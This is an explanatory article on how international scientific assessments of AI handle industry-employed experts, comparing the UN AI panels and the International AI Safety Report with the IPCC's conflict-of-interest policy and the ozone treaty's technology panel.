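# Industry-employed scientists in international scientific assessments of AI

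## What a scientific assessment is and where industry scientists take part

Governments can learn what research has established about artificial intelligence (AI) from international panels of experts, who read the literature, weigh it and publish a summary. Some panel members, advisers and draft reviewers work for companies that build AI. An industry-employed scientist here means a researcher or technical expert whose main employer is a company. Panels on climate and the ozone layer faced the same situation decades earlier and wrote detailed rules for it. The AI panels are newer and started with fewer rules.

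### What an assessment does

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form decision makers can use. "Formal" means that an outsider can easily identify the participants, the product and the authority that issued it. The requirement to publish excludes a scientist's memo to one minister. The definition allows assessments to include new research. For the AI panels, the term has a narrower meaning, in which appointed experts summarise and weigh existing research for governments without prescribing policy.

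An assessor judges which studies deserve trust, where they conflict and how confident a reader should be, but runs no experiments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the best-known body of this kind, expects its authors to grade the certainty of their findings and set out rival views that have significant scientific support (IPCC, 2013). It matters who makes these judgements partly because outsiders find them hard to check.

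Policy advice goes further than assessment, because an adviser tells a government what to do. Scientists writing an assessment may report that a safeguard fails against a certain attack, but the government decides whether to restrict the product. The IPCC describes this role as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the founding resolution of the UN's AI panel, uses "non-prescriptive" instead of "neutral". The distinction between assessment and advice can be small. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the ozone treaty's technology experts give technical recommendations when countries ask for them but may not recommend policy.

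An assessment is even further from regulation. The UN's AI panel sets no rules and enforces no standards, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Companies still have reason to care about how assessments are worded. In the National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, a US committee reviewed thirty years of environmental assessments and found that some had first put a problem on the political agenda. Others can settle a scientific question that has stalled a policy debate.

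### Three AI bodies and two older models

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. According to the UN, its 39 members came from governments, companies and civil society. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended how countries should govern AI together. Strictly speaking, the UN Advisory Body was a policy body, not a scientific assessment. It is relevant here because it proposed the scientific panel that followed and had to decide how company employees could serve as independent experts.

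The *International AI Safety Report* (the AI Safety Report) came out of the UK's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it and supplied the secretariat (UK government, 2025). An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, and focuses on their risks.

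The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026. The panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and it published a preliminary one on 1 July 2026. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

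The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its volunteer authors assess climate research, generally in three volumes. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a full round takes five to seven years, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) serves the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, it was formed in 1990 when two earlier panels merged. Article 6 of the treaty requires member countries to review their controls at least every four years, based on expert reports. TEAP covers technology and cost in those reports, especially what industry could use instead of the banned substances.

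The AI for Good Global Commission is another UN body that is easy to confuse with these. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, convened it in 2026. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported the news on the day the UN Scientific Panel published its preliminary report. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chair the commission. Common Dreams lists Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the members.

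The AI for Good Global Commission is a policy body, not a scientific assessment. Its *About Us* page describes its output as "calls to action", short statements of shared priorities with projects attached. Its *Strategic Overview* promises to draw on scientific research, as most policy bodies do, but the commissioners' task is not to weigh the literature. They serve as leaders of companies, states and agencies. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), an open letter from more than 45 organisations and experts, objected to the line-up and asked for strong representation of civil society and academia. That is a sensible complaint about a forum, where the issue is who gets a voice. In an assessment, there is also the worry that participants may not have interpreted the evidence impartially, and adding seats would not resolve it.

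### Who controls the text

How much an expert's employer matters depends on how much control the expert has over the wording. Under the rules for the first AI Safety Report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers draft the text, and the chair has the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers, and the content, including its phrasing. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes its writing team, under the chair, as jointly having full discretion over the content.

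Everyone else on that report can only try to persuade them. The chair appoints senior advisers, who guide the writers and comment on drafts. Government nominees sit on an Expert Advisory Panel that also reads drafts. If the nominees cannot agree, the chair decides, and a nominee who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. Ireland's nominee used that right in 2024 to complain that the interim report was too negative in tone. A state may nominate anyone, including a company employee. TechRound noted that the early members included Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony.

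Reviewers from companies and civil society send in comments, which the writers adopt where they see fit. Bengio and colleagues name eighteen organisations as industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The secretariat collates comments and coordinates edits. It has no vote on the science, but it has indirect influence because it advises the chair on whom to recruit as writers.

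The UN Scientific Panel has no such hierarchy of roles. All its members commit to both drafting and reviewing, so each of them is an author. A Meta employee on the Panel therefore helps write the text, whereas one who reviews the AI Safety Report sends comments to the people writing it. The Panel may consult outside experts only informally, and the UN secretariat neither directs the scientific work nor approves the findings. It is less clear what the co-chairs can do that other members cannot. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments failed to agree on detailed rules and left the Panel to write its own.

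The IPCC divides the work among more roles. Lead authors write the chapters, and coordinating lead authors take responsibility for whole sections. Contributing authors supply a passage, a graph or some data for the lead authors to incorporate. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), review editors make sure that authors properly consider reviewers' comments and that the text reflects real controversies, but they may not write or review the material they oversee. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, a power that no AI body gives them.

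### Kinds of company tie

"Works in industry" covers people in very different situations. The UN Scientific Panel includes people in most of these situations, judging by the short biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page.

The Panel members with the closest ties to industry work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, so the Panel's discussions of the dangers of advanced models concern their employers' products.

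Employees of other technology firms are slightly further removed from the development of the most dangerous models. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells business software that includes AI, and is also a professor at Stanford. A firm like Salesforce may want models to be cheap and lightly regulated even if it doesn't build the most dangerous ones itself. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, is harder to classify because Microsoft builds its own models and is a major investor in OpenAI.

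When a state controls a company, the interest at issue may be the government's as much as the company's. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, and the Russian state owns a majority of the bank. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, Ukraine voiced concern about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

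Founders are hard to classify by their main job alone. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, where he is chief science officer, and also holds a physics professorship. Vukosi Marivate co-founded the company Lelapa AI but works mainly at the University of Pretoria, so he does not count as industry-employed. The UN's biographies do not list shareholdings, but founders commonly own part of their companies, and a professor with a large shareholding can have more to gain or lose from a company's performance than a salaried engineer does.

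Former employees raise a similar problem. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, since 2023. People who leave a company may still own shares in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, says that many experts on frontier AI own equity in the companies concerned, and recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits. People also move into industry, so a list of interests that was accurate when work began can be wrong by the time the report comes out. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Pascale Fung as a senior adviser who contributed before she took up a role at Meta.

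Another group, which may well be the largest, is academics who receive company funding but are not employed by industry. The best figures come from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on the subject in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. Only 8% had a company employee as an author, but 49% had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, through a job, a grant or joint work. Joint work was the most common tie and is a weaker one than money, so 49% is not the share of company-funded papers. Still, a rule covering only employees would have missed most of the ties. Many of these academics may not think of themselves as having a tie, since *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) speculates that researchers often regard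 such links as irrelevant to their choices.

### A researcher and the employer's models

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A researcher at one of those companies might have a say in how an assessment words that finding.

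The researcher may know how the test worked, how close the model came to the danger threshold, and which results the company never published. Outsiders mostly don't know these things. Pouget and colleagues stress that much of the most current data on what frontier models can do and how people use them is proprietary. Experts who have never worked with such a test could read too much or too little into its results, or describe models that the companies have already replaced.

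The same researcher draws a salary from the firm whose product is being assessed, and perhaps owns some of its shares. This is a conflict of interest in roughly the IPCC's sense, an interest that could impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. The direction of the pressure is unclear, because a company might want mild wording to keep regulators away or a text that makes its models sound formidable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite consistent evidence from other industries that research with company links tends to favour the results the companies prefer, and they argue that badly aligned incentives can produce this bias without fraud or interference. In their own sample, papers with industry ties were over-represented in work on how users share misinformation and scarce in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. They could not show that company money had caused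 the difference.

Both considerations have influenced governments. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that states fought over how much influence they themselves should have on the UN Scientific Panel, but widely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies. The General Assembly then appointed a Panel that, by Oweke's count, includes four people whose main job is at a big American technology company.

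## How the IPCC defines a conflict of interest and applies it to authors

The IPCC assessed climate research for more than twenty years with no written rule on its authors' outside interests. The rule it adopted in 2011 is based on whether someone could gain from a report's conclusions, which other scientists judge case by case and in private. It doesn't bar people for working in industry, and oil-company employees have written and edited chapters under it.

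### How the rule arose

In 2009 hackers published emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics presented them as proof that the science was false. Thorstensen (2015), in a study of IPCC authors who hold patents, traces the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy to that affair. The InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and found that it had no such policy for its leaders or lead authors. The climate scientist Judith Curry quotes the relevant passages on her blog. People had complained to the reviewers about the IPCC chair, who advised energy companies and sat on their boards, and about authors who assessed their own research. The Council did not investigate whether the complaints were fair, but it recommended a "rigorous" policy because the public has to be able to trust the IPCC's expert judgements.

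The IPCC set up a task group to write the policy. The group rejected the rules for salaried UN staff, which already applied to the IPCC's secretariat. The IPCC's *Proposal by the Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011) calls them "inappropriate for volunteer scientists and a potential barrier to participation". The staff rules are mainly meant to stop officials from profiting through a firm that does business with their organisation, and the background paper of the IPCC's *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011) points out that they don't help with keeping volunteers. IPCC authors have jobs elsewhere, and a climate expert's job nearly always has something to do with climate. The group therefore borrowed from institutions that also depend on volunteers, above all the US National Academy of Sciences.

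The IPCC's member governments adopted its conflict of interest policy at their 33rd session, in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. At the 34th, in Kampala that November, the IPCC (2011) added the procedures, a disclosure form and a Conflict of Interest Committee.

The group's April draft was stricter than the adopted text. It counted the mere appearance of impaired judgement as a conflict, whereas the adopted text calls this only a "potential" conflict, which people must declare but reviewers may dismiss. The draft also gave decisions about conflicts to five people chosen by the heads of the IPCC's two parent organisations, partly to make them independent of the IPCC. Governments instead settled on a committee of the IPCC's elected leaders and two members with legal expertise from the parent organisations. They also created a group of outside experts to advise the committee, but a later amendment removed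 that group.

### What counts as a conflict

The IPCC's current conflict of interest policy (IPCC 2011, last amended in summer 2024) covers the chair and other elected leaders, coordinating lead authors, lead authors, review editors, and the professional staff who support the three working groups (on physical science, on impacts and on cutting emissions). Contributing authors don't fill in a disclosure form, because the task group thought they had no decisive part in the drafting. The policy doesn't cover outside reviewers of drafts either. An oil company's staff can therefore supply a passage or comment on a chapter without declaring anything under the policy.

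The IPCC defines a conflict of interest as any current professional, financial or other interest that could "significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question someone's objectivity are a potential conflict, which that individual must disclose. The reviewers don't assess anyone's character or ability to stay objective despite the interest, which seems sensible because they would have little way of judging either.

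The IPCC distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias, which is a strongly held view. An author who has argued for nuclear power for thirty years has a bias, and the IPCC's remedy is to put that author on a team with people who hold different views. A conflict of interest exists where the author "could secure a direct and material gain through outcomes in an IPCC product". Balance is a poor remedy for a conflict of interest, because adding an author with shares in a wind company to offset one with shares in a coal company leaves the team with two conflicted authors. The task group also used the distinction to address a concern that the policy might shut out business.

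The two passages set different tests, and the difference matters considerably for industry employees. The general definition covers an unfair advantage for any organisation, so a benefit to the author's employer could count, but the passage on bias requires that the author stand to gain directly and materially. An oil-company economist whose salary stays the same whatever the chapter concludes might therefore have a conflict under the general definition but not under the passage on bias. The guidance note attached to the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* is closer to the second reading, because it joins the two tests with an "and". But the same note requires people to declare their employers' relevant interests.

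The IPCC considers only current interests. A pending job application counts, but the possibility of applying for a job in the future does not. A past job stops counting once it can no longer reasonably affect the person's behavior.

The form has nine headings. Authors declare their pay from any employer or client with an interest in the subject, along with research support, investments, patents, board seats and any testimony they are giving for a company or other organisation. They also state who pays for their IPCC travel. They don't have to declare broadly diversified funds. Answering "yes" doesn't disqualify anyone by itself. Apart from these prompts, authors decide which interests are significant and relevant. The task group knew of stricter systems in which people list all their assets and someone else picks out the relevant ones, but noted that these can seem invasive and make more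 work for everyone.

### Who reads the form and what can follow

An author's conflict-of-interest form goes to the working group's support staff. The working group's bureau, the scientists governments elected to lead it, must evaluate the form before the author starts work. Authors report changes every year. The bureau can refer a hard case to the Conflict of Interest Committee, and an author who disagrees with the bureau can ask the committee to review its decision. The committee directly reviews the elected leaders' forms, and its members step aside when their own case comes up.

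All of this is confidential. The secretariat keeps the forms for five years after the assessment cycle ends and then destroys them. The policy includes no explicit reason for the secrecy, which seems to have come from two sources. The InterAcademy Council had suggested confidential forms, following US practice, and the working group on impacts had worried so much about confidentiality that its interim rules replaced the form with a private conversation. There were more open models at the time. The Royal Society in London let members of the public see its experts' declarations by appointment, and TEAP, the ozone treaty's technology panel, makes its members' declarations public.

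If the reviewers find a conflict, they discuss with the author how to resolve it. The author might sell some shares, or step aside from the discussions and decisions that the interest affects. These remedies work well for an investment but less well for a job, because few people will resign to write an IPCC chapter, and a coordinating lead author can't coordinate a chapter while stepping aside from much of it.

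Authors who can't resolve a conflict normally can't serve. The IPCC allows an exception for an author who makes a "unique contribution", if it can keep the conflict from harming the report. The committee decides these cases and must publish the conflict and its reasons for tolerating it. The US academy has a similar exception for cases where no comparable expert is available, but the task group remarked that it may be impossible to prove that no such expert exists anywhere in the world. The IPCC's standard is hardly easier to meet, though it leaves the committee more room for judgement.

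### The committee's record

On 1 March 2013 the committee reviewed 45 forms and found no conflict, according to the IPCC's (2016) review of how the policy had worked. All 45 forms came from elected leaders who sat on the IPCC's Bureau or on the bureau that oversees its methods for counting emissions, so this was not a finding about authors. The committee worried mainly about governments, not companies. It advised its members to distance themselves from their roles as national delegates at the UN climate talks, and it had the secretariat seat senior IPCC leaders away from their delegations when governments approved reports.

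In 2015 the committee received 87 forms from candidates for election. The form then had only three questions, and many of the first candidates to reply answered each with just "No". The committee's chair wrote to governments to ask for fuller answers, and the secretariat wrote to the candidates. If a form still had too little detail, the committee read the candidate's CV instead. After resolving a few issues before the vote, it again found no conflict. The 2016 review acknowledged that the committee had had very little information, and the longer form came afterwards.

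The IPCC (2025) appointed 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees for its current, seventh assessment, and put all 664 through the conflict-of-interest process. For its latest report, published in March 2026, the committee read 46 updated forms from elected leaders and the working groups' annual reports on conflict-of-interest issues. It found everything in order and identified no conflict (IPCC, 2026).

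The reason for so clean a record is unclear. People with serious conflicts may not put themselves forward, or may sell their shares before anyone has to rule on them. The definition may also be too narrow to catch much. The individual cases are more informative than the committee's reports, which don't settle the question because they give no count of authors who gave up an interest, stepped aside or lost a place.

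### Oil-company employees

The author list for the working group on cutting emissions in the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report* includes Mustafa Babiker of Saudi Aramco, Arthur Lee of Chevron and Tsutomu Kajino of Toyota's central research laboratories. When the group's report came out in 2022, Truthout wrote that Babiker was one of two coordinating lead authors of the chapter on perspectives across sectors and that Lee was review editor of the chapter on energy systems.

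Babiker, an economist, is again a coordinating lead author in the current cycle. *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* (Mathiesen, 2025) reported that he has worked for Aramco for almost two decades and that the Saudi government nominated him. His chapter, the sixth in the report on cutting emissions, is about policies, governance and international cooperation. According to illuminem's summary of the same title, it deals explicitly with corporations' role in global warming. The summary also mentions his strong academic record and former US vice-president Al Gore's warning that the appointment could damage the IPCC's credibility.

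*Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* (Mathiesen, 2025) had reported in June that critics called the nomination "political capture". A Saudi spokesperson replied that the country, like other member states, works constructively to keep the IPCC's reports scientifically rigorous. For the December 2024 meeting that planned the new reports, though, Babiker had three nominators besides the Saudi government: an Indian research institute, the Third World Network (which campaigns on development), and the IPCC's own Bureau (IPCC, 2025).

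Babiker must declare his job under the policy because Aramco pays him and has an interest in the subject. Whether the job is a conflict depends on which of the two readings the bureau applies. The broad reading seems to fit, since a chapter on climate policy could plausibly help or hurt an oil company. The narrow reading would require evidence that Babiker himself stood to gain, and it is hard to link one chapter's wording to one economist's pay. The committee identified no conflict in the working groups' reports for 2025, the year of his appointment, so the bureau presumably applied something like the narrow reading. The bureau does not have to explain its decision, since the committee must publish its reasons only when it allows a conflict that nobody could resolve.

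Julia Steinberger, an ecological economist and a lead author of the 2022 report, regards oil-company authors as an untenable conflict of interest. She told Truthout that a person who fills in the forms may still have their employer's interests at heart.

There is little evidence that the two employees changed what the 2022 report said. Its chapters described the fossil-fuel industry's efforts to block climate policy and rebutted some of the industry's favourite arguments. A leaked draft of the summary for policymakers named "vested interests" as an obstacle, and the published version did not. However, the sociologist Robert Brulle, whose work the report cites, blamed the cut on the political process of approving the summary. This doesn't rule out a less obvious influence on the chapters, because nobody knows how they would have read with other people in charge.

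### Campaigners and the charge of bias

Sven Teske worked for Greenpeace when he was a lead author of the IPCC's 2011 special report on renewable energy. One scenario the report examined in depth came from a study he had led for Greenpeace and a trade association of renewable-energy companies. The IPCC's press release opened with that scenario's finding that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. Critics attacked the release, which came out in the same month as the IPCC's new conflict-of-interest policy.

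By the IPCC's definition, Teske's enthusiasm for renewable energy was a bias. He believed in it, and nobody has shown that he stood to profit personally from the report, so the remedy was to surround him with authors who held other views. But the complaint was also about his role in assessing his own work and his employer's. The InterAcademy Council had suggested that the IPCC consider this issue. Under the US academy's rule, assessing one's own work is acceptable when that work is part of a wider body of material, but is a conflict when it is the main thing under review. The IPCC's definition includes no such rule. Teske might have met the US standard anyway, because the report surveyed well over a hundred scenarios.

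The IPCC was once stricter about campaigners. The physical science group's interim guidance of October 2010 treated a lead author's seat on the board of an advocacy group as a conflict of interest. The 2011 policy requires the author to disclose such a seat if it is significant and relevant, and the bureau may decide that it is harmless. Teske had moved to the University of Technology Sydney by the time he took part in the December 2024 planning meeting, and expired interests don't count.

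Curry thinks qualified people from both Greenpeace and ExxonMobil should be able to review drafts or perhaps serve as contributing authors, but not as lead authors. Her proposal is easy to apply and does not depend on a theory of what motivates people. But it would move people from these organizations into roles for which the IPCC requires no disclosure.

In the current cycle, critics including an oil industry group have objected to an academic author's role. Friederike Otto of Imperial College London is a coordinating lead author of the chapter on regional climate and extreme weather. She co-founded World Weather Attribution, a group that estimates how far climate change has made particular heatwaves or storms worse or more likely. Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey (2025), in *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author*, reported that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and an arm of a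 US oil producers' association object to her role because plaintiffs use such studies in lawsuits against oil companies. Otto replied that her IPCC work has nothing to do with litigation. The IPCC pointed to its selection of author teams, its rounds of review and its conflict-of-interest policy.

The critics have described Otto's point of view and how other people use her research. They haven't identified anything she gains, so by the IPCC's definition their objection is about bias at most. If she were giving expert testimony for one of the plaintiffs, she would have to declare it on the form. Her position resembles Teske's in one respect, since her chapter covers a field she helped to build. But that is true of many good IPCC authors, and a rule against it would exclude the people who know the literature best.

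### Patent-holders

A patent is closer to what the IPCC means by a direct and material gain. For example, a patent on a method of capturing carbon dioxide may become more valuable if a chapter concludes that the method is cheap and safe.

To count the IPCC contributors in this position, Thorstensen searched for the names of about 650 authors, editors and reviewers from four IPCC documents in the World Intellectual Property Organization's database and Google's patent search. He kept patents and applications on climate-related technology, including fossil-fuel extraction, filed before the relevant document came out.

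| IPCC document | People | Patent-holders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture and storage (2005) | 140 | 27 | 19.3% |
| Expert meeting on geoengineering (2011) | 67 | 2 | 3.0% |
| Physical science, geoengineering chapters (2013) | 151 | 6 | 4.0% |
| Mitigation of climate change (2014) | 271 | 16 | 5.9% |

He had expected more patent-holders wherever a report dealt with a single technology. The carbon capture report fits that expectation, but the geoengineering meeting doesn't. The share of patent-holders also varied widely between chapters of the same report. In the 2005 report, eight of the eleven people on the chapter about turning carbon dioxide into minerals and industrial products held patents. In the 2014 report, the chapter on buildings had the highest share, at 29%, while seven of the sixteen chapters had no patent-holders. One contributor to that report had 89 patents.

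Academics made up 19 of the 27 patent-holders in 2005 and 14 of the 16 in 2014, so here too a rule about employers alone would have missed most of the ties. In 2005, university researchers were about as likely to hold a patent (25%) as people from business (27%). Thorstensen considers academics with patents the clearest case for concern because readers assume they are neutral, whereas readers can see a company employee's affiliation.

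Thorstensen argues that the patents are a sign of conflicts of interest, meaning a higher risk of skewed judgement, but he doesn't claim to have shown that any particular person had one. His count includes reviewers, whom the policy doesn't cover. A patent may also belong to the inventor's university, and many patents never earn any money. He cites research from several countries in which more senior or accomplished scientists patent more, so a panel that recruits the best people will end up with some patent-holders. Since 2011 the IPCC has required authors to disclose significant and relevant intellectual property, and the current form has a separate question on it. The completed forms are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat his count from the declarations or see how the bureaus responded.

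### Is the rule too lax?

Governments disagreed about the policy from the start. Several governments and one working group chair thought the first draft lacked rigour, while others found it too elaborate. The World Health Organization offered the task group a stricter model. Its experts had to report their employment over the past four years and any ties to the tobacco industry. Someone with a declared interest generally could not chair a group, and no more than half of a group's experts could have one. The other participants were also told of any interest that might be significant. If the IPCC had adopted these rules and treated coordinating lead authors as chairs, Babiker could probably have written part of a chapter but not led one.

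One argument for the milder rule is that IPCC authors volunteer years of work to a report (the current working group reports aren't due before mid-2028), and a long or intrusive declaration gives them another reason to decline. The IPCC also has to recruit from every region, including places where few people have the relevant expertise. In addition, co-authors and several rounds of outside review limit any one author's control over a chapter. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, made this point in Otto's defence, and it applies equally to Babiker.

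The argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. With more than five nominees for every place, the IPCC could exclude some people under a stricter rule and still fill its teams. But that ratio is an average, and a narrow technical field may have fewer candidates. If the IPCC had banned patent-holders in 2005, it would have lost most of the team on carbon dioxide minerals, and it might have struggled to find replacements who understood the processes as well.

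There are decent grounds for letting conflicted experts write, but weaker grounds for keeping the decisions about them secret. The IPCC already prints each author's employer beside their name, and a short public note on what else the author declared and how the bureau dealt with it would add little paperwork. It might put off a few people who would rather not discuss their investments in public. But readers can now see that an Aramco economist is helping to lead a chapter on climate policy, and they can't find out why the bureau thought that was acceptable.

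## Why the ozone panels admit industry experts, and on what terms

The IPCC accepts company employees as authors if their interests pass a private review. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel has included experts from chemical and equipment makers on its committees for more than thirty years, and the treaty's website now publicly lists their employers and the shares they say they own.

### Different panels for different questions

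Article 6 of the treaty requires governments to use scientific, environmental, technical and economic information when they review its controls. They must convene experts in these fields at least a year before each review, and the experts have a year to report, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*. At their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the treaty's members endorsed a panel for each field.

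The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer. A second panel reports on what the extra ultraviolet light does to health and the environment. TEAP, which combines the technical and economic panels, reports on which substitutes work, what they cost and how soon they could replace the banned chemicals. It leaves most of the detail to technical options committees. There are now five, covering foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide (a pesticide), medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration.

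The ozone panels recruit from different sectors. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects* (1999) reports that researchers planned and wrote the science panel's assessment, and that the environmental panel's members came mainly from universities and research institutes. The committees of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) mixed experts from industry, government and academia. For the 1998 assessments, 304 researchers worked on the science and 230 technical experts worked on the substitutes.

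Because of this division, an engineer at a refrigerator company can help judge whether a compressor will run on a new gas without helping to estimate how fast the ozone layer is thinning. A biased answer from the engineer might delay a ban, but it can't lower the estimate of the damage. But the two questions overlap. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), among the first substitutes, also damage ozone, so the case for them depended on atmospheric science as well as engineering.

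Governments could hardly have answered the question about substitutes without people from industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals the treaty bans, date from 1928, when chemists wanted a safe gas for home refrigerators. Manufacturers later put them into air conditioners, foams, solvents and medical products, and each use needed its own replacement. Some of the best solutions required no new chemical. By 1990 experts had found other ways to clean electronics, and had shown that fire services could stop using halons, a related group of chemicals, to train staff and test equipment. People who run production lines or maintain fire extinguishers are more likely to think of these solutions than atmospheric chemists are.

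Companies also held much of the information. Industry paid for almost all of the early search for alternatives to CFCs, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010), a sociologist's history that draws heavily on an earlier one by Edward Parson. The first technology assessments examined whether a substitute would substantially affect a product's performance or reliability, and the product's maker was usually in the best position to know.

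The organisers were still wary of the companies with most to lose. In 1989 they excluded CFC producers because they expected obstruction. They later admitted producers' experts to the committees but not to TEAP, which oversees the committees. Under the current rules at least, keeping these experts off TEAP gives less protection than it seems to, because TEAP must forward a committee's final report unchanged, apart from corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. TEAP can attach its own comments.

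### The terms of 2012

TEAP's members were already filling in disclosure forms in the 1990s. In 2011 governments asked the panel to revise its draft guidelines on recusal. A year later the governments adopted the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which contains new terms of reference, a code of conduct and conflict-of-interest guidelines. The decision's preamble mentions the IPCC's new Conflict of Interest Committee, and some of its wording is very close to the IPCC's.

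Governments nominate and appoint TEAP's members, who should number about 18 to 22. Each committee's co-chairs appoint its other members, about 20 in all, after consulting TEAP and the expert's government. Terms last up to four years and are renewable. About half of the experts should come from developing countries, and nobody who currently represents a government at the treaty's meetings may serve. Members act as individuals and take no instructions from an employer. They write their reports by consensus and must include minority views, so a company's expert can record a disagreement but can't remove the majority's finding.

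The code of conduct bars members from accepting significant gifts from anyone likely to have dealings with the panel, and from representing an outside interest before it. It also bars them from exploiting non-public information they learn through the work. This last rule is important on a committee of competitors, where a refrigerant maker's employee may hear a good deal about another company's products.

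The guidelines define a conflict of interest much as the IPCC does, except that the appearance of impaired objectivity is enough to create a conflict. The interests of a member's partner and dependants also count, but strong opinions do not.

Read literally, the definition of a conflict of interest would cover most company engineers on the committees, because a refrigerant maker gains when experts call its product a good substitute. But employment doesn't disqualify anyone, because the guidelines also call for members with "different perspectives and affiliations", and members with a conflict are usually recused from a defined area of work rather than removed from the committee. The guidelines, which are "principle-based" by their own description, don't specify when an employer's stake in a topic is large enough to require recusal.

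Members disclose their interests every year and must report any material change within 30 days. The guidelines' examples include jobs and consultancies, shares (but not general mutual funds), patents, research grants and advice to governments. Members must also name whoever pays for their work on the panel. They may withhold information on a few grounds, such as national security and commercial confidentiality, but they must say that they are doing so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. This seems a good compromise for company employees, who may have signed confidentiality agreements.

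If someone raises a possible conflict of interest, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle it by talking. They can consult an advisory body made up of the president of the treaty's annual meeting and the co-chairs of its working group, who represent governments, and can also ask for an outside mediator. If that fails, the co-chairs of a committee can recuse an ordinary member, who may appeal to TEAP. Recusing a member of TEAP, or upholding a recusal on appeal, takes three-quarters of TEAP, and the person concerned has no vote. On a panel of twenty, that means 15 of the other 19, so five colleagues could block it. The threshold protects members from a hostile majority, but it also makes a popular member hard to recuse.

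A recused member may have to withdraw from both the discussion and the decision, or only from the decision. Even a member recused from both may answer the committee's questions, so the committee can use an expert's knowledge without giving the expert a say in the conclusion.

### Who sits on the refrigeration committee

According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC Members*, the committee on refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps had 42 members in November 2026, about twice as many as the 2012 terms suggest. The table groups them by main employer, based on the affiliations and jobs they declare.

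| Main employer | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of refrigerants, equipment or vehicles | 15 | 36% |
| Self-employed, or own small consulting or testing firm | 10 | 24% |
| University | 9 | 21% |
| Research institute | 2 | 5% |
| Industry body | 2 | 5% |
| Non-governmental organisation | 2 | 5% |
| Intergovernmental organisation | 1 | 2% |
| Government agency | 1 | 2% |

The 15 in the top row include a consultant whom the page lists under Carrier, an American air-conditioning maker that pays for the consultant's time on the committee. The 15 come from twelve corporate groups, because Carrier, Daikin and Trane have two people each. Manufacturers are the largest group, but even with the two industry bodies added they make up only 17 of the 42, or 40%.

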